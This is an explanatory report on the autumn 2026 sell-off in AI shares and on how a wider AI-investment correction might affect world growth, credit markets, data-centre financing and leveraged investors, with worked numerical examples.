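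That second fall had several causes. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, had stepped down as chief executive amid a personal scandal, and reports emerged on 20 November that the American securities regulator was examining the company's accounting. Anthropic's huge share sale on 19 November tested how much investors would pay for AI companies while interest rates were rising. Many investors also doubted that the spending on AI would be profitable. NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) quotes Michael Antonelli, a strategist at the investment firm Baird, who told the Associated Press that the idea of unlimited AI spending was "ending as we speak", though he did not think the wider bull market was over.

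Companies in the Nasdaq Composite, the exchange's broader index, lost more than $4 trillion that week, Dow Jones reported in an article carried by Morningstar. International Business Times' *AI Stocks Lose $6 Trillion. Pension Funds Face Hidden Exposure Risks* (2026) gives another widely quoted figure, but it counts only AI shares and was published before most of that week's selling, so adding the two totals would be a mistake.

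Prices began to recover on 23 November, when Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, but the recovery was uneven. Shares fell steeply on the morning of 25 November and then regained most of the loss, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). AI shares were still climbing on 1 December, as Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reported, but Nvidia led another fall three days later, described in 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026).

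| Period in 2026 | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | −4.4% | −5.5% | Stanciuc; The Straits Times |
| 9 to 13 November | +2.5% | not given | CNA |
| 16 to 20 November | not given | about −10% | Croucher |
| 20 November alone | −3.7% | −5.3% | NPR |
| 20 November to 1 December | +7% | nearly +10% | calculated from closing levels in NPR and Xinhua |
| 4 December | −1.5% | about −2% | 24/7 Wall St. |

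The S&P 500 closed on 20 November a little more than 10% below its October record, and by 4 December it had regained about half of that loss. Investors call any fall of 10% a correction, so by that definition one has already happened. But it was about a fifth the size of the dot-com fall and lasted weeks rather than years.

### How far the trouble spread

Shares abroad fell too. Japan's and South Korea's main indices each lost more than 5% on 20 November, and European shares dropped sharply. Reports differ on how widely US shares fell. An Associated Press report published by NPR says that most shares outside technology rose that day, while Xinhua counted ten of the S&P 500's eleven sectors as falling. Both can be true, because a few large companies can pull down a sector in which most shares rise. Either way, technology fell much further than any other sector.

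In credit markets, the borrower's strength mattered most. A company's spread is the extra yield it pays compared with a government. Spreads for companies with good credit ratings rose by 11 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) while the S&P 500 fell by about 10%, according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026). On a new $10 billion bond, that adds $11 million a year in interest, which is trivial for a hyperscaler. Even after the rise, these spreads had been wider about three-quarters of the time since the 2008 crisis.

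Borrowing costs were much higher for weak companies. Those rated CCC, near the bottom of the scale, paid a spread of more than 12 percentage points over the government's rate, and the gap between them and other risky borrowers was the widest on record. The sell-off cannot fully explain these spreads, because many of the companies have nothing to do with AI and their spreads had passed 10 percentage points earlier.

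CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to rent out computing power for AI, is a clearer case. On 5 November, the yearly price of insuring its debt against default for five years rose to a record 12.7% of the amount insured. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, as is usually assumed, that price implies about a one in five chance of default each year (12.7 ÷ 60 ≈ 21%). The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also want payment for taking the risk.

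On 20 November, at least, investors bought government bonds for safety, as the optimists would expect, and the yield on the ten-year US Treasury bond fell from 5.04% to 4.93%. The bond has a duration of about 8, so its price rose by roughly 0.9%. That gain offset only about a quarter of the loss on an equal investment in the S&P 500 that day.

By 2 December the yield was back at 5.08%, above its level before the fall, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). The report attributes that day's rise to jobs data, which strengthened expectations that the Federal Reserve would raise its interest rate. The higher yield is therefore not evidence for the Committee's fear that investors would worry about public debt, but it does show that safe-haven buying can affect yields less than a central bank that is raising rates.

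The Bank of England found only limited spillovers in its November report, but wrote that hedge funds had amplified the swings in AI shares by reducing their borrowing. It said gilt markets had worked well, and the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices had stayed within its normal range. Hedge funds' net repo borrowing against gilts had also fallen somewhat since July, which left fewer leveraged positions to unwind. The Bank added that "in a more severe shock", losses on shares could lead global investors to sell other assets, including government bonds.

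### What each side can conclude from the autumn

Those who think the Committee overstates the danger can fairly point out that AI shares lost trillions of dollars and the rest of the financial system coped. Strong companies could still borrow, Treasury prices rose on one of the worst days, and the Bank of England itself found little spillover. The American economy also showed no sign of immediate harm. A survey of manufacturers indicated an eleventh month of expansion in November, and consumer confidence rose.

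But the fall stopped early, and forced selling does not grow in proportion to losses. For example, a fund might buy £300 of shares with £100 of its own money and £200 of borrowed money. Its lender caps the fund's holdings at four times the fund's own money.

| Fall in share prices | Value of shares | Fund's own money | Shares it must sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £270 | £70 | none |
| 15% | £255 | £55 | £35 |
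| 20% | £240 | £40 | £80 |

After a 10% fall, the fund is still within its limit. It reaches the limit at a fall of about 11%, and each further drop forces it to sell. Real funds have different limits, and some were already cutting their borrowing in November. But the example shows how the Bank could see limited spillovers and still worry about a larger shock. The autumn's results are good evidence about the effects of a 10% fall, but much weaker evidence about one of 30%.

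The Committee's argument begins with investors lowering their forecasts of AI earnings and then of economic growth. In November, investors were instead reacting largely to an election, a scandal at one company and rising interest rates, while Nvidia's revenue was still doubling. Restrictions on data centres could eventually reduce both AI earnings and growth, but not within three weeks. The sell-offs therefore provide evidence on whether losses on shares would force sales in other markets, but little on whether a lasting disappointment with AI would slow the economy and strain public finances.

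The autumn's events also give little support to the pessimists. CoreWeave's troubles show that some lenders to AI companies are at risk, but nobody disputed that. It is worrying that the Federal Reserve is about to raise rates while the market is falling, but it can reverse course quickly if the economy weakens.

### Where the views part

Four disagreements remain, and someone could be an optimist on one and a pessimist on another.

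1. How far would growth fall? The optimists expect companies to cut their spending and come out stronger. The pessimists expect those cuts to cost suppliers their orders while households, poorer on paper, also spend less.

2. Would losses reach lenders and leveraged investors? Shareholders can absorb a great deal, but more of the boom now runs on debt, and hedge funds hold shares and government bonds with borrowed money.

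3. Would government bond yields rise or fall? A flight to safety and cuts in central banks' rates would lower them. Forced sales, or doubts about public debt, would raise them.

4. Would several risks strike at once? An AI correction in a calm world might be manageable. The Committee's concern is with one that arrives alongside an energy shock, high public debt and fragile private credit, when the authorities have less room to respond.

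## How far global growth would fall

Economists who have modelled an AI correction mostly estimate that it would reduce world output by about 1%, spread over a year or two. The world economy would still grow, though more slowly than in most years of this century, and the United States and a few Asian economies would lose the most. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed fall in share prices, which is usually 20%, much less than in the dot-com crash.

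### Investment in data centres and chips

A fall in share prices reduces gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output, only if somebody then spends less. AI companies would probably be among the first to cut back. A hyperscaler can keep building after its shares have halved, because most of its money comes from its own business, but its shareholders may want it to stop. A company that depends on outside finance may have to stop. In October 2026, two Australian data-centre companies put off selling shares to the public because markets were volatile, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026).

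AI investment adds to economic growth only when spending rises from one year to the next. Suppose American companies spend $500 billion on it one year and $800 billion the next. Leaving imports aside for now, the extra $300 billion adds about 0.9% to US output, which is roughly $32 trillion a year. If they spend $800 billion again in the third year, AI investment adds nothing to growth, so growth slows even though companies are building as much as before. If they cut spending back to $500 billion instead, the drop subtracts about 0.9% from output.

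Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. He guessed that without this investment, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have raised growth elsewhere enough to make up about half of the difference.

The Bank of England's forecast of the hyperscalers' bond sales in 2026 implies capital spending of very roughly $800 billion, about twice the 2025 figure, if such sales equal about 36% of that spending, as Goldman Sachs estimates. The increase is worth a little over 1% of US output, before subtracting imports and the companies' spending abroad.

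Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said in October 2026 that AI investment was keeping world growth at around 3% (Shalal and Wee, *AI investment keeps global growth around 3%, with major Asia benefits*, 2026). The IMF expects growth to fall from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.1% in 2026, then rise to 3.4% in 2027 (Xinhua, *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct*, 2026). It believes the AI boom is offsetting much of the damage from the energy shock, so the headline figures understate both effects.

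The IMF already assumes in its forecast that the boom in AI demand will moderate, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026). A correction would hurt growth to the extent that investment fell further or faster than this assumption implies.

The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032. That is an average of 3.6% of GDP a year, more than the country spent on building the railways, the electricity grid or the internet. Halving spending at that level would cut demand by 1.8% of GDP, and the economic damage when the boom ends could be greater the longer it lasts.

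### Where the equipment comes from

Much of this spending pays for goods that other countries make. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up spending and then subtract imports:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre in Texas, including $60 million on servers from Taiwan. US investment rises by $100 million and US imports by $60 million, so US output rises by $40 million. Taiwan's exports rise by $60 million. If the company cancels the project, the United States loses $40 million of output and Taiwan loses $60 million of exports.

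Estimates of how much AI investment adds to US growth can depend heavily on how they treat imports. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, concluded in early 2026 that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025, largely because so much of the equipment was imported. Furman's 92% covers only half of that year, but it is higher mainly because he counted everything companies bought, wherever it was made. Hatzius's figure may be too low, because part of the price of an imported server is Nvidia's profit on a chip designed in California, and trade statistics do not reliably attribute such profits to the country that earned them.

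If American companies cut AI investment by $300 billion and imports made up 60% of it, as in the Texas example, the United States would lose $120 billion of output, or about 0.4%. Foreign suppliers would lose $180 billion of sales. Taiwan and South Korea together produce less than a tenth as much as the United States, so if they bore that whole loss, it would equal about 6% of their combined output. Their actual loss would be smaller, because Japan, Mexico and others would share it and because Taiwan and South Korea would import fewer parts themselves. It could still cause a recession in a chip-making economy, even though the effect on the United States would be small.

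South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, and Japan's were up by a fifth, according to 凤凰网. The same article says these exports have been hiding weak consumption in Asia, so little else would keep growth going if they fell. The OECD expects the Korean economy to grow by 3.8% in 2026 and then slow as chip exports ease, according to 中财网's *AI投资强劲支撑 OECD上调2026全球增长预测* (2026). That forecast does not assume a correction. AsiaOne's *IMF warns of slowing Asian growth, spillover from rising yields* (2026) reports that the IMF named a correction in the AI boom among the main risks to Asian growth.

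Taiwan and South Korea are probably among the AI-reliant economies that the Committee did not name in July. Their two main customers are the United States and China, which, Kurtenbach reports, account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment. If the disappointment were confined to American companies, Chinese orders might hold up.

Some of the fall in spending would come from lower prices rather than fewer machines being bought. The OECD found that the rush to build has raised the prices of specialised components, power equipment and building materials, as well as the profits of a few producers, according to Yicai. Those prices would fall if demand dropped, so a chip exporter would earn less even on the chips it still sold. Growth figures would understate that loss because they exclude price changes.

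### What households would cut

People who own shares spend less when they feel poorer. Economists call this the wealth effect, and the basic calculation is short:

change in consumption = change in wealth × share of each lost dollar that is cut from spending

If American households lose $10 trillion and cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, consumption falls by $300 billion a year, or about 0.9% of US GDP. Gita Gopinath estimated that they would lose $20 trillion in a crash on the scale of the dot-com crash, in which the S&P 500 lost about half its value, so a $10 trillion loss corresponds very roughly to a 20% to 25% fall in share prices.

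The figure of 3 cents has good support. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek, in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021), estimated 3.2 cents a year. The effect is hard to measure from national figures, because good economic news raises both share prices and spending, even if neither affects the other. The three economists instead compared American counties, using the dividends reported on tax returns to work out how many shares residents owned. Residents of some counties own far more shares than residents of others, so they gain more when the whole market rises.

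They then looked at jobs and pay between 1989 and 2015. After the stock market rose, employment and pay grew faster in counties with more share wealth. The growth was in businesses that serve local customers, such as shops and restaurants, as one would expect if local shareholders were spending more. Employment in industries that sell to the whole country did not respond. If wealthy counties simply did better in good times, employment in those industries should have grown faster too.

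The study is a limited guide to a crash. It inferred spending from local pay, using an economic model. Because it compared counties, it also missed anything that affects them all equally, such as a change in interest rates or a national loss of confidence. Most of the market movements in its data were ordinary. A sudden fall of 40% might frighten people into cutting spending by more than 3 cents per dollar lost, or might have less effect if they expected prices to recover.

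The response built up over about two years, so a loss of 0.9% of GDP would not all come in the first year. Households whose shares had risen quickly might not yet have raised their spending to match, and would have less to cut. The richest tenth of Americans own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, and most of them can absorb a loss without changing how they live, which helps explain why the figure is 3 cents rather than 20.

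Gopinath expected a crash on the dot-com scale to cut US consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by about two points. If spending fell by 3 cents for each dollar of wealth lost, the $20 trillion loss in her scenario would reduce it by $600 billion, or 1.9% of GDP. Her estimate therefore relies on a very large fall in share prices rather than an unusually strong spending response. The IMF had already noted the same month, October 2025, that capital gains were supporting consumption much as they had in the late 1990s.

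### Finance and confidence

A correction would also hurt companies with no connection to AI if investors became more cautious about lending. November's sell-off barely raised borrowing costs for companies with good credit ratings, but many weak companies already faced borrowing costs that were too high for them to expand.

A correction could help some borrowers. Hyperscalers' share of new bonds from companies with good credit ratings has risen from less than 1% to 10% in two years, according to *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026). If hyperscalers stopped borrowing, lenders would have more money for other borrowers, and any upward pressure from AI investment on global interest rates would ease. Financially strong companies might therefore pay higher interest rates for a few months and then lower ones, unless credit losses led banks to cut lending to all borrowers.

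Confidence is harder to measure. A company that doesn't know how bad things will get may delay hiring or buying equipment, and if many companies do the same, sales fall and the caution looks justified. Much of this spending comes back once the uncertainty passes, so the delay makes the first year worse but may not change where the economy is five years later.

Besides company profits, a cyberattack or an incident involving the most capable AI models could set off the shock to confidence, according to Georgieva. The OECD estimated that a single serious AI failure in the United States could cost between $11 billion and $85 billion, Yicai reports. Even the upper figure is less than 0.3% of US GDP, so an accident would do most of its damage to growth indirectly, for example by leading investors or regulators to halt new projects.

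### The modelled scenarios

Forecasters combine these effects using models of the world economy. They start with a baseline, which is their forecast if nothing unusual happens. They then add a shock, such as a fall in share prices, and calculate how far output drops below the baseline.

The IMF modelled three paths for AI in its October 2026 *World Economic Outlook*. In the worst, AI raises productivity less than hoped, investors lower their forecasts of technology profits, and US shares fall by 20% while credit becomes harder to get. World GDP is 1.1% below the baseline by 2028, according to *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管* (葛, 2026), an interview with Deniz Igan of the IMF's research department. US output is 1.8% lower and Asia's is 1.7% lower. Asia's loss could be nearly as large, even though the fall in shares begins in New York, if Asia makes much of the equipment used for AI.

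In the OECD's downside scenario, published on 4 December, growth is 0.7 percentage points lower in 2027 and 0.6 lower in 2028 (AIAIAI.FYI, *OECD lifts 2026 global growth to 3.2%*, 2026). The OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, called it "a pretty doom and gloom scenario" (Common Dreams, *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’*, 2026). The scenario also assumes that energy prices stay high, so the fall in share prices causes only part of the loss.

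Bloomberg's scenario has the quickest effect. Ana Galvao, one of its analysts, told Yicai that her team assumed a 20% fall in US shares, a jump in uncertainty, higher borrowing costs and a temporary halt to data-centre investment. World GDP would be 1.3% lower in the first year, a loss of about $1.6 trillion, and US growth would almost stop. Galvao said the losses could be larger if banks ran into trouble.

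| Forecaster | Assumed shock | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | Moderate fall in AI shares, tighter credit | World growth 0.4% lower |
| IMF, October 2026 | US shares down 20%, tighter credit | World GDP 1.1% lower by 2028 (US 1.8%, Asia 1.7%) |
| OECD, December 2026 | Dear energy, further falls in world shares, investors demand more for taking risk | World growth 0.7 points lower in 2027, 0.6 in 2028 |
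| Bloomberg, December 2026 | US shares down 20%, uncertainty, dearer credit, halt to data-centre investment | World GDP 1.3% lower in the first year |

The first row comes from *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026), in which the IMF warned that the damage could be much greater if technology investment fell more sharply. The IMF's estimate has since risen from 0.4% to 1.1%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the first is an effect on growth and the second is a cumulative loss by 2028.

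The same distinction affects the rest of the table. The OECD's two reductions in growth would together leave output about 1.3% below the baseline by the end of 2028. Bloomberg's economists estimate the same loss within a year. If the IMF's total loss of 1.1% by 2028 were spread evenly over 2027 and 2028, it would take a little over half a point off growth in each year. 凤凰网, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the IMF's worst case would cut growth by up to 1.3 points in 2028 alone. That is hard to reconcile with the 1.1% total, and Igan's figure is safer because it comes from the IMF itself.

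A rough check shows that the IMF could reach its 1.8% figure for the United States without unusual assumptions. A $10 trillion loss of household wealth would reduce US output by about 0.9%, and a $300 billion cut in AI investment would reduce it by about 0.4% after allowing for imports. Together these make 1.3%, which leaves half a point for more expensive borrowing, weaker confidence and further spending cuts by people who lose work. The size of the investment cut is a guess, so this check doesn't prove that 1.8% is right.

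The models probably agree as well as they do because they use similar shocks. US shares fell by about 10% in the autumn, so a 20% fall is only twice as large as one that markets have just come through. If output losses rose in proportion to the fall in share prices, a 50% fall would reduce world output by nearly 3%, based on the IMF's estimates. Output losses might rise faster than that, because forced selling and bank losses become more likely the further prices drop.

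### Growth after the dot-com crash

World growth fell from about 4.8% in 2000 to 2.5% in 2001 and was still below 3% in 2002. US growth dropped from about 4% to 1%. Part of the slowdown was a return to normal after an exceptional year, so forecasts made at the time are a better comparison. In October 2000 the IMF expected the world economy to grow by 4.2% in 2001, about 1.7 percentage points more than it did. That shortfall is larger than any of the world losses in the table.

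The crash did not cause all of that. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates to 6.5% in 2000, oil had become more expensive, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 came in the middle of the American recession. But the world was growing faster before that crash than it is now, so a much smaller slowdown would bring growth down to about the same rate as in 2001. In the OECD's scenario, growth would be 2.6% in 2027. The OECD's baseline is 3.2% this year, according to Euronews' *Global economy to grow 3.2% in 2026 despite energy shock, OECD says* (2026), and 3.3% in each of the next two years.

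American business investment fell in both 2001 and 2002, but consumption grew by about 2.5% in each year, even though households had lost trillions of dollars on their shares. This is evidence against a collapse in household spending after a crash, but rising house prices, tax cuts and cheaper mortgages were supporting consumption at the time, and it might well have grown faster without the crash. Americans also have more of their wealth in shares today.

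The countries that made the hardware suffered more. Taiwan's economy grew by more than 6% in 2000 and Singapore's by about 9%, but both shrank by more than 1% in 2001. Their share prices had crashed too, but much of the damage occurred because foreign customers stopped ordering.

### Whether productivity gains would make up the loss

A technology can keep raising productivity after the share prices of the companies behind it fall. American output per hour rose by about 4% a year in 2002 and 2003, faster than during the dot-com boom, as companies learned to use the computers and networks they had already bought. Optimists about AI can reasonably expect something similar. Georgieva thinks AI could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade. Over two years, that would nearly offset the 1.1% loss the IMF estimates.

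But the IMF's correction begins when investors learn that AI is not raising productivity as they had hoped, so the hoped-for gain cannot be used to offset the loss. An offset is more plausible in the correction Andrew Bailey described to the BBC, in which AI works but investors have paid too much for companies that lose to their rivals. Forecasters may also have already included some of the gain in their baselines, and subtracting that part from the loss would count it twice.

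The figure of half a point a year is not settled. In January the IMF gave a range of 0.1 to 0.8 points a year over the medium term, according to the Korean outlet fnnews (2026). The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) found that estimates of AI's effect on productivity range from modest to transformative. The IMF's optimistic October scenario is fairly cautious. In it, faster AI adoption raises world productivity by 0.8% over ten years, and world GDP is 0.6% above the baseline by 2029.

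A correction could also slow the development of AI. The OECD warned that if disappointed investors made finance more expensive, companies would delay or abandon data centres, leaving less computing power for developing and running AI. The data centres they had already built would lose value quickly as chips improved. The OECD estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys on the most advanced AI chips has been growing by 49% a year, which means it more than triples in three years. Older data centres would therefore be less useful than the fibre-optic cable of 1999, which telephone companies could still use many years later. However, the same progress in chips would make it cheaper to start building again.

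Even real gains in productivity may not prevent a slump in the short run. In 2002 and 2003 American companies produced more with fewer people, and the number of jobs kept falling until the middle of 2003, nearly two years after the recession officially ended. Higher productivity raises the amount an economy can produce, but companies still need buyers, and people who have lost their jobs or savings buy less.

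### Whether interest rate cuts would cushion demand

In 2001 the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate eleven times, from 6.5% to 1.75%, which is probably one reason the recession was mild. Chodorow-Reich and his two co-authors calculate that a 20% change in share prices would change total US pay by at least 1.7% after two years, unless the central bank acts to counter it. A central bank that responds quickly could prevent a good part of the loss, though rate cuts usually take a year or more to have their full effect.

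A correction would give central banks one reason to cut interest rates, because AI investment is adding to inflation and a fall in investment would ease some of that pressure. In another of the IMF's scenarios, demand for AI hardware exceeds what Asian factories can supply. US inflation is 0.4 percentage points higher by 2028, and the Federal Reserve raises its rate by about 0.7 points in response, according to 葛. High energy prices could still limit how far central banks could cut after a correction.

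Lower interest rates would help some of those hurt by a crash more than others. They make mortgages and car loans cheaper, which helps American builders and car makers and may help replace the spending that shareholders cut. They do much less for a Korean chip maker whose customers already have more data centres than they can use. The Federal Reserve cut rates in 2001, but Taiwan still went into recession.

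## Whether losses would reach lenders and leveraged investors

The growth estimates would be worse if an AI correction damaged banks and they stopped lending. Some lenders would certainly lose money, because weak companies as well as strong ones have borrowed to build data centres. British banks look able to bear their share of the losses. Much less is known about the hedge funds and private credit funds that act as intermediaries between banks and AI companies.

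### How AI companies pay for data centres

Hyperscalers funded most of their AI infrastructure from profits until 2025, when, according to the Bank of England's July report, AI companies' investment needs outgrew the cash their businesses generated. In December 2025, analysts expected hyperscalers' capital spending in 2028 to be less than $600 billion. By July, they expected it to be more than $1 trillion. In December, the Bank had cited industry estimates that about half the money for AI infrastructure over five years would come from outside financing, mostly debt.

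The simplest way for a hyperscaler to borrow is to sell bonds to the public, which it must repay whatever happens to the data centre. Most hyperscalers have little debt for their size and credit ratings of AA- or better, so they find buyers easily. They accounted for 3% of outstanding dollar bonds from companies with good ratings at the end of 2025, but for more than 15% of those issued in 2026 up to early May. Lagarde (2026), the European Central Bank's president, told members of the European Parliament in November that this borrowing had raised the hyperscalers' own interest costs, but that euro area investors had absorbed the bonds smoothly.

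A company can also sell new shares, as Alphabet did in the second quarter of 2026 to raise just under $85 billion. This is safer for the financial system, because shareholders cannot demand their money back.

Weaker companies pay more to borrow and have fewer choices. Some sell high-yield bonds, which have low credit ratings. AI companies made up 1% of a leading index of these bonds at the end of 2025, but 41% of new American issues, excluding refinancing, in the first half of 2026. Others borrow from private credit funds. The OECD estimated that the share of private credit going to AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

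A hyperscaler can avoid borrowing by leasing a data centre that another company builds with borrowed money. The lease commits the hyperscaler to years of rent. The owner is often a special-purpose company, which exists only to hold that project. Its lenders have a claim on the project and on whatever the hyperscaler has guaranteed, and most of the debt stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet. The Bank of England warned in July that these arrangements can increase the debt on each data centre and make it harder to see who would bear a loss.

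### Who would lose on Meta's Louisiana data centre

In October 2025, Meta announced one of the largest such deals, a joint venture with funds run by the American investment firm Blue Owl Capital to own a data-centre campus called Hyperion in rural Louisiana. The buildings and their power and cooling equipment would cost about $27 billion. The Blue Owl funds took 80% of the venture and Meta kept 20%. Most of the money came from bonds that mature in 2049, and the fund manager Pimco was the largest buyer. The bonds paid 6.58%, roughly a percentage point more than Meta's own long-term bonds at the time.

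Meta rents the campus on initial four-year leases with options to extend. Few investors would buy a 24-year bond backed only by a four-year lease, so Meta added a guarantee. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years of operation and the campus has lost too much value, it must compensate the venture, up to a cap.

If AI revenue falls short, Meta will at first keep paying rent, and its shareholders will bear the loss, because it has signed the leases and its advertising business brings in far more than the rent. Lenders are less certain to be repaid if Meta decides not to extend the leases, since few other companies would want a huge campus in Louisiana during a glut of computing power.

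Suppose the venture still owes $20 billion at that point and can sell the campus for only $8 billion. (The figures in this example are invented to show the order in which investors would take losses.) The Blue Owl funds lose their stake. If Meta's guarantee covers the whole $12 billion gap, the bondholders are repaid in full and Meta's shareholders bear the cost. If the cap limits Meta's payment to $9 billion, the bondholders lose $3 billion, or 15% of what they are owed. They would lose more only if Meta itself defaulted.

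The deal therefore moves debt off Meta's balance sheet but leaves Meta with much of the risk. That is good for the lenders as long as the tenant is as strong as Meta. CoreWeave is weaker, and its unsecured notes due in 2031, which give holders no claim on particular assets, recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar, according to Faisal (2026) in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. An investor who bought the notes at face value and sold at that price would have lost about a quarter of the money, even though CoreWeave had not defaulted.

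Lenders also face the risk that the assets they finance will lose value before the debt is repaid. Most AI debt so far has paid for buildings and runs for more than ten years, but a building that cannot power or cool the latest chips may lose its value sooner. Chips lose value faster than buildings, and JP Morgan estimates that funding them could take more than $2 trillion over five years. Nobody is sure how quickly chips lose value. Shortages have kept older chips in use, which suggests a longer life, but each improvement in new chips makes the old ones worth less.

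### Suppliers that fund their own customers

CoreWeave's relationship with Nvidia is a well-documented example of circular financing. Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave and owns some of its shares. In September 2025, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion, Nvidia also agreed to buy until April 2032 any computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others. CoreWeave can cite that commitment when it borrows to buy more Nvidia chips. If demand for computing fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips, lose money on its CoreWeave shares and have to pay for the unsold capacity. Faisal reports fears that a "Bank of Nvidia" is propping up companies across the supply chain.

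Such arrangements can inflate share prices. In a simplified example, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a start-up, which spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit before tax and other costs, although overall it has spent $3 billion in cash and received shares in the start-up. If investors expect the profit to recur every year and value the chipmaker at 25 times its profits, its market value rises by $175 billion. If the start-up then fails, the chipmaker writes off its $10 billion investment, and its shareholders could also lose the $175 billion increase in market value.

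Circular financing can be sound. A supplier often knows its customer's business better than a bank does, and if a start-up's own customers pay it enough, the supplier's investment earns a return. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a particular deal is sound. In the foreword to the ECB's November review, ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić wrote that circular financing was making underlying demand hard to gauge. In the late 1990s the American company Lucent lent telephone companies money to buy its equipment. Many of them went bankrupt after 2000, and Lucent lost those customers and billions of dollars on the loans.

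Lenders who spread their money across many AI companies may also get less protection than they expect. Hyperscalers buy from chipmakers and builders, and provide data centres that OpenAI and Anthropic use to serve customers. If the hyperscalers cut their spending, all of these borrowers would suffer at the same time.

### What the debt figures include

Three large numbers appear in coverage of the Bank's warnings, and they measure different things.

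| Figure | Who owes it | What it counts | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | AI-related borrowers worldwide | New debt | 2026, up to early September | Dina |
| More than $305 billion | Hyperscalers | New bonds | All of 2026, a forecast | Morningstar |
| Slightly more than $4 trillion | Hyperscalers | Existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities | Total outstanding, as estimated in November | EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) |

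The first two figures measure borrowing during a period, and the third covers everything the hyperscalers have promised to pay or might have to pay. The figures overlap, so adding them would count a bond that Amazon sold in June 2026 and has not repaid three times. The first figure is larger than the second, even though it covers fewer months, because many companies besides the hyperscalers are borrowing for AI. The Bank found that AI bond sales exceed the British government's when chipmakers and data-centre operators are included.

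The $305 billion is about 8% of the bonds that companies with good credit ratings are expected to sell worldwide in 2026. This is consistent with the hyperscalers' share of more than 15% early in the year, because that figure covered only dollar bonds and the hyperscalers borrow mainly in dollars.

The $4 trillion includes future rent and guarantees, which may cost nothing, so it measures neither debt nor expected losses. Suppose a hyperscaler agrees to rent a data centre for $1 billion a year for 15 years. That could add up to $15 billion to the total, though the company has borrowed nothing and will have the use of the building. If it turns out to need only half the space and cannot sublet the rest, it wastes $7.5 billion.

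The list of companies has changed too. The Bank counted five hyperscalers in July, and Faisal names SpaceX as a sixth in the November estimate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, reported that the ECB also arrived at more than $4 trillion, but only for commitments off the companies' balance sheets. The Bank's total includes debt on the balance sheet as well, yet it is not clearly larger, so the two central banks must have counted different companies or different kinds of commitment.

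Before the subprime crisis, banks also kept large risks off their balance sheets. Many of their vehicles held long-term mortgage debt but funded it with loans that lasted weeks or months, so they needed rescuing almost at once when lenders refused to renew those loans in 2007. The AI vehicles, by contrast, have mostly sold bonds that run for more than ten years, and bondholders cannot demand early repayment just because they are nervous, so losses would probably emerge more slowly.

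Hyperscalers can easily afford the interest on their new bonds. At 6%, $305 billion of bonds costs about $18 billion a year, while the companies are spending roughly $800 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly from their own cash. Their other commitments are a heavier burden, because if the $4 trillion fell due evenly over ten years, they would owe $400 billion a year. Richard Saperstein suggested that hyperscalers could respond to a downturn by building less and keeping the cash, but they cannot quickly cancel contracts to buy or rent. As their free cash flow shrinks, they also depend more on investors' willingness to lend.

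### Hedge funds and their prime brokers

Falling share prices can also hurt lenders that have never financed a data centre. A prime broker lends a hedge fund money to buy shares and holds the shares as collateral. The fund must cover a minimum fraction of their value with its own money, and if prices fall, the broker makes a margin call, which is a request for more money.

Suppose a fund buys $100 million of chip shares with $25 million of its own money and a $75 million loan, and the broker requires the fund's own money to make up at least 20% of the shares' value. If prices fall by 10%, the shares are worth $90 million and the fund's own money falls to $15 million, or about 17%. The fund must find another $3 million in cash or sell $15 million of shares to repay part of the loan. If it does neither, the broker can sell the shares.

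The broker gets its $75 million back unless it has to sell the shares at more than 25% below their starting price. One fund's failure would rarely push prices down that far. The danger is greater when many funds hold the same shares and their brokers try to sell at the same time.

Losses from a leveraged investor reached its lenders on a small scale in March 2021, when the investment firm Archegos could not meet its margin calls. Archegos had used several banks to build up huge positions in a few companies, and no bank could see how much Archegos owed the others. The banks that sold quickly lost little, but Credit Suisse was slower and lost about $5.5 billion. Together, the banks lost more than $10 billion. The wider financial system coped, but Archegos's positions were in only a handful of companies, whereas AI shares make up about half of the main American index.

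In July, the Bank of England's Committee reported that leverage in share markets had risen. Part of the evidence came from prime brokers, whose share-market balances with hedge funds had grown by around 40% worldwide in a year to reach a record, according to information from supervisors. The funds had also concentrated their holdings in sectors such as semiconductors.

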